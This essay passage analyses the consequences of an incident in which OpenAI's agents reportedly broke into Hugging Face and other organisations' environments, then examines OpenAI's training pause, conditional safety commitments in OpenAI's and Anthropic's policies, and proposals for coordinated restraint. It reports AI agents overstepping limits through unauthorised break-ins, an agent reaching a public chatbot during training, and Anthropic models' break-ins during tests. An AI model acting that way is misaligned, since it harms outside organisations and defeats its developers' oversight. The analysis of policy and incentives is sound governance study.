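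Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their review of the attack did not cover how the company had handled warnings in earlier weeks.

| Who bore the harm | What it involved |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face | A break-in, and the work of investigating it |
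| Other outside organisations | Unauthorised access to environments they ran |
| OpenAI | Compromised research systems, extra monitoring, paused training and a shelved release |
| Other developers | Inquiries, new audits and proposed laws that also apply to them |

### What OpenAI lost

Some of OpenAI's losses came directly from the attack. Its systems needed attention, and it brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and other advisers to check what the models had done inside its network and elsewhere (OpenAI, 2026).

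Other losses came from OpenAI's response. In August it paused some frontier training and announced that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. It also shelved a new model planned for release in October.

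InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the pause hurt its competitive position. Several incidents led to the pause, including the attack on Hugging Face and one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task.

A plant's feedback is automatic, but OpenAI chose to pause training, and a company that took the attack less seriously would have avoided much of the loss. This kind of feedback is therefore weakest for the developers that most need it. Fear of lawsuits or regulators may also have influenced OpenAI, in which case the pause was partly a response to the threat of outside penalties.

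How far the pause set OpenAI back also depended on what its rivals were doing. Anthropic delayed the pretraining (the first main stage of training) of new advanced models by six weeks, and said the delay was unrelated to any security incident. If the two pauses overlapped, OpenAI lost less ground to Anthropic than the length of its own pause suggests.

There is little sign that customers imposed a penalty. OpenAI describes losing progress during the pause, not losing business because of the attack. Its shares were not publicly traded in July, so there was no market price from which to measure investors' reaction, as there was in the chemical industry.

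The attack also did not stop OpenAI from preparing its next flagship model, Astra, for release. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model was the company's first to reach the framework's "Critical" level of hacking ability. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance at each step. If customers had strongly penalised the July attack, OpenAI would have had more reason to hesitate before marketing a model with these abilities. The stronger safeguards OpenAI attached to the release may have reassured customers.

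### What fell on other developers

The political response affected companies that had no part in the attack. The White House accord requires all six signatories to plan for the kind of break-in that OpenAI's models carried out, and the FRONTIER Act's testing requirement would apply to other developers as well as OpenAI.

OpenAI was not the only cause, since Anthropic had also disclosed break-ins by its own models during tests. A Senate inquiry into the attack concerned OpenAI, while a Federal Trade Commission inquiry covered several developers. The FTC inquiry reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so it is weak evidence that one company's lapse brought scrutiny on the others.

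Rules that apply to every developer may reduce OpenAI's profits without weakening its position against its rivals. In the race models, a team that slows down by the same amount as its competitors can still win. New rules could even hurt a small, careful company more than a large one that caused an accident, since the large company can more easily afford to comply.

Shared harm can also lead companies to cooperate. Barnett and King argue that chemical companies created Responsible Care partly because a shared problem worsened after Bhopal. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI fits this pattern, although the timing alone doesn't show that the attack prompted it.

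### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer that expects to share the harm from a rival's lapse may decide that its own caution achieves little. Two leading companies have put a version of this reasoning into their safety policies.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* covers the case in which another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI then "may adjust our requirements", on four conditions:

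- It must confirm that the risks have really changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

OpenAI introduced this wording in April 2025. The rewrite announced in August 2026 may change it, but on 1 September OpenAI still linked to the 2025 page as its current framework.

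Anthropic's policy has changed more. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The policy also includes three promises that depend on competitors.

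| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
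| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that it could adopt with similar or less effort | Make a significant effort to match the safeguard, without necessarily delaying |

"Highly capable" here means, roughly, that a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that AI is dramatically speeding up AI progress. None of the three promises requires Anthropic to delay when a careless competitor has a similar model. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even then, but it doesn't promise to.

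If Anthropic judges that the industry's risks are high and goes ahead partly because rivals would create those risks anyway, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals'. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose its directors, must both approve. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any safeguards already in place.

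### Why relaxing safeguards is not a sanction

A developer that relaxes its own safeguards because a rival has lapsed takes nothing from that rival, which keeps its customers, computing power and access to shared information. The public now faces two careless developers instead of one. The developer is acting more like a good strain of rhizobia that stops fixing nitrogen because its neighbour has stopped than like a pea that starves a poor nodule.

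Suppose three companies each have safeguards worth 10 points, and one cuts its own to 4. If the others penalise it and keep their standards, the average is 8 even if the penalty fails. If they lower theirs to 5, which is still more protective than the offender's, the average falls below 5. OpenAI's other conditions should prevent such a large cut, because the company would have to conclude that the cut barely raised the overall risk, but OpenAI would make that judgement itself.

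The threat of retaliation in kind can still discourage a lapse. In the two-team race model with a 60% risk of disaster, an unsafe team earns 61.0 per round against a safe rival, but only 30.8 once the rival becomes unsafe too. The threat is credible because the rival raises its own payoff from 0.6 to 30.8 by carrying it out. A team that foresees this has a reason to stay safe and earn 51.

Like reciprocity, the deterrent fails in a short race. Using it also does far more damage than a sanction, because it exposes people outside the race to a second unsafe team.

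### The defence of conditional promises

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those "with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier, so its restraint could leave the world less safe. The same problem arises in the race models, where a safe team facing an unsafe one loses almost everything.

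The argument depends on how much good the careful developer does by staying in the race. Suppose a careless developer has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and a more careful one has a 10% chance if it continues without the safeguards it thinks necessary. If the careful one pauses, the total risk is 20%. If it continues and the risks are independent, the total is 28%. Continuing would be safer only if its research and influence cut the careless developer's risk to below about 11%. That might happen if competitors copied its safeguards, but a developer that profits from staying in the race has a reason to overestimate its influence.

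The new wording can also be defended as more honest. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic insider, points out that the company could always revise its policy and had said it might do so if other developers did not follow similar commitments. On this view, the wording now describes what Anthropic would have done anyway, and rivals can rely on it more than on a promise that Anthropic would break under pressure.

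Critics reply that readers had good reason to take the old promise at face value. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that the earlier text was clearly presented as unconditional, which makes the change "massive". Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the commitments Anthropic abandoned include a promise not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous.

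A conditional promise is more believable, but it protects the public less when a rival is careless, which is the case that matters most. Switching to a conditional promise also makes other developers' promises harder to trust, because it shows that a company can withdraw a commitment as the competition gets closer.

Conditional promises could still support cooperation in the part of the race models' dilemma zone where developers need only assurance about one another. But Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' caution depends on every competitor with a highly capable model. If four competitors each had a 90% chance of meeting the standard, and their choices were independent, all four would meet it only about 66% of the time. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each competitor, and present evaluators could supply little.

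### Making restraint mutual

The July 2026 employee letter on pacing was an attempt to make restraint mutual, so that a developer would not have to slow down alone. Employees have some power to support this, because every developer needs skilled staff, many of whom could work for a rival. If researchers left a company that broke its commitments, the loss would fall mainly on that company, as a sanction should. But signing a letter doesn't withhold labour. Executives can learn from it that a slowdown would have support among their staff, but not whether a competitor has slowed down.

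Company leaders have since made similar proposals, including Amodei's call for the industry to coordinate its pace. In September OpenAI called for international standards, partly to solve collective action problems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. InfoCom's December report describes a more specific plan from Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Developers would agree on capability thresholds and show they had adequate safeguards before crossing each one.

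The plan would make caution less of a disadvantage, since every developer would face the same requirement. OpenAI illustrated the problem with its own pause, saying it had stopped without knowing whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that the company would rather give up building superintelligence than risk losing human control, and that it had called on other leading laboratories to take the same position.

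Developers that share a threshold need a common way to measure models against it. OpenAI favours combining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' scores, but they come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot check them.

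For the first threshold, developers would have to show that they can monitor their models well enough. This is a sensible place to start, since OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. But the plan leaves open how anyone would enforce the thresholds and what governments would do, so a developer that crossed one without adequate safeguards might lose nothing.
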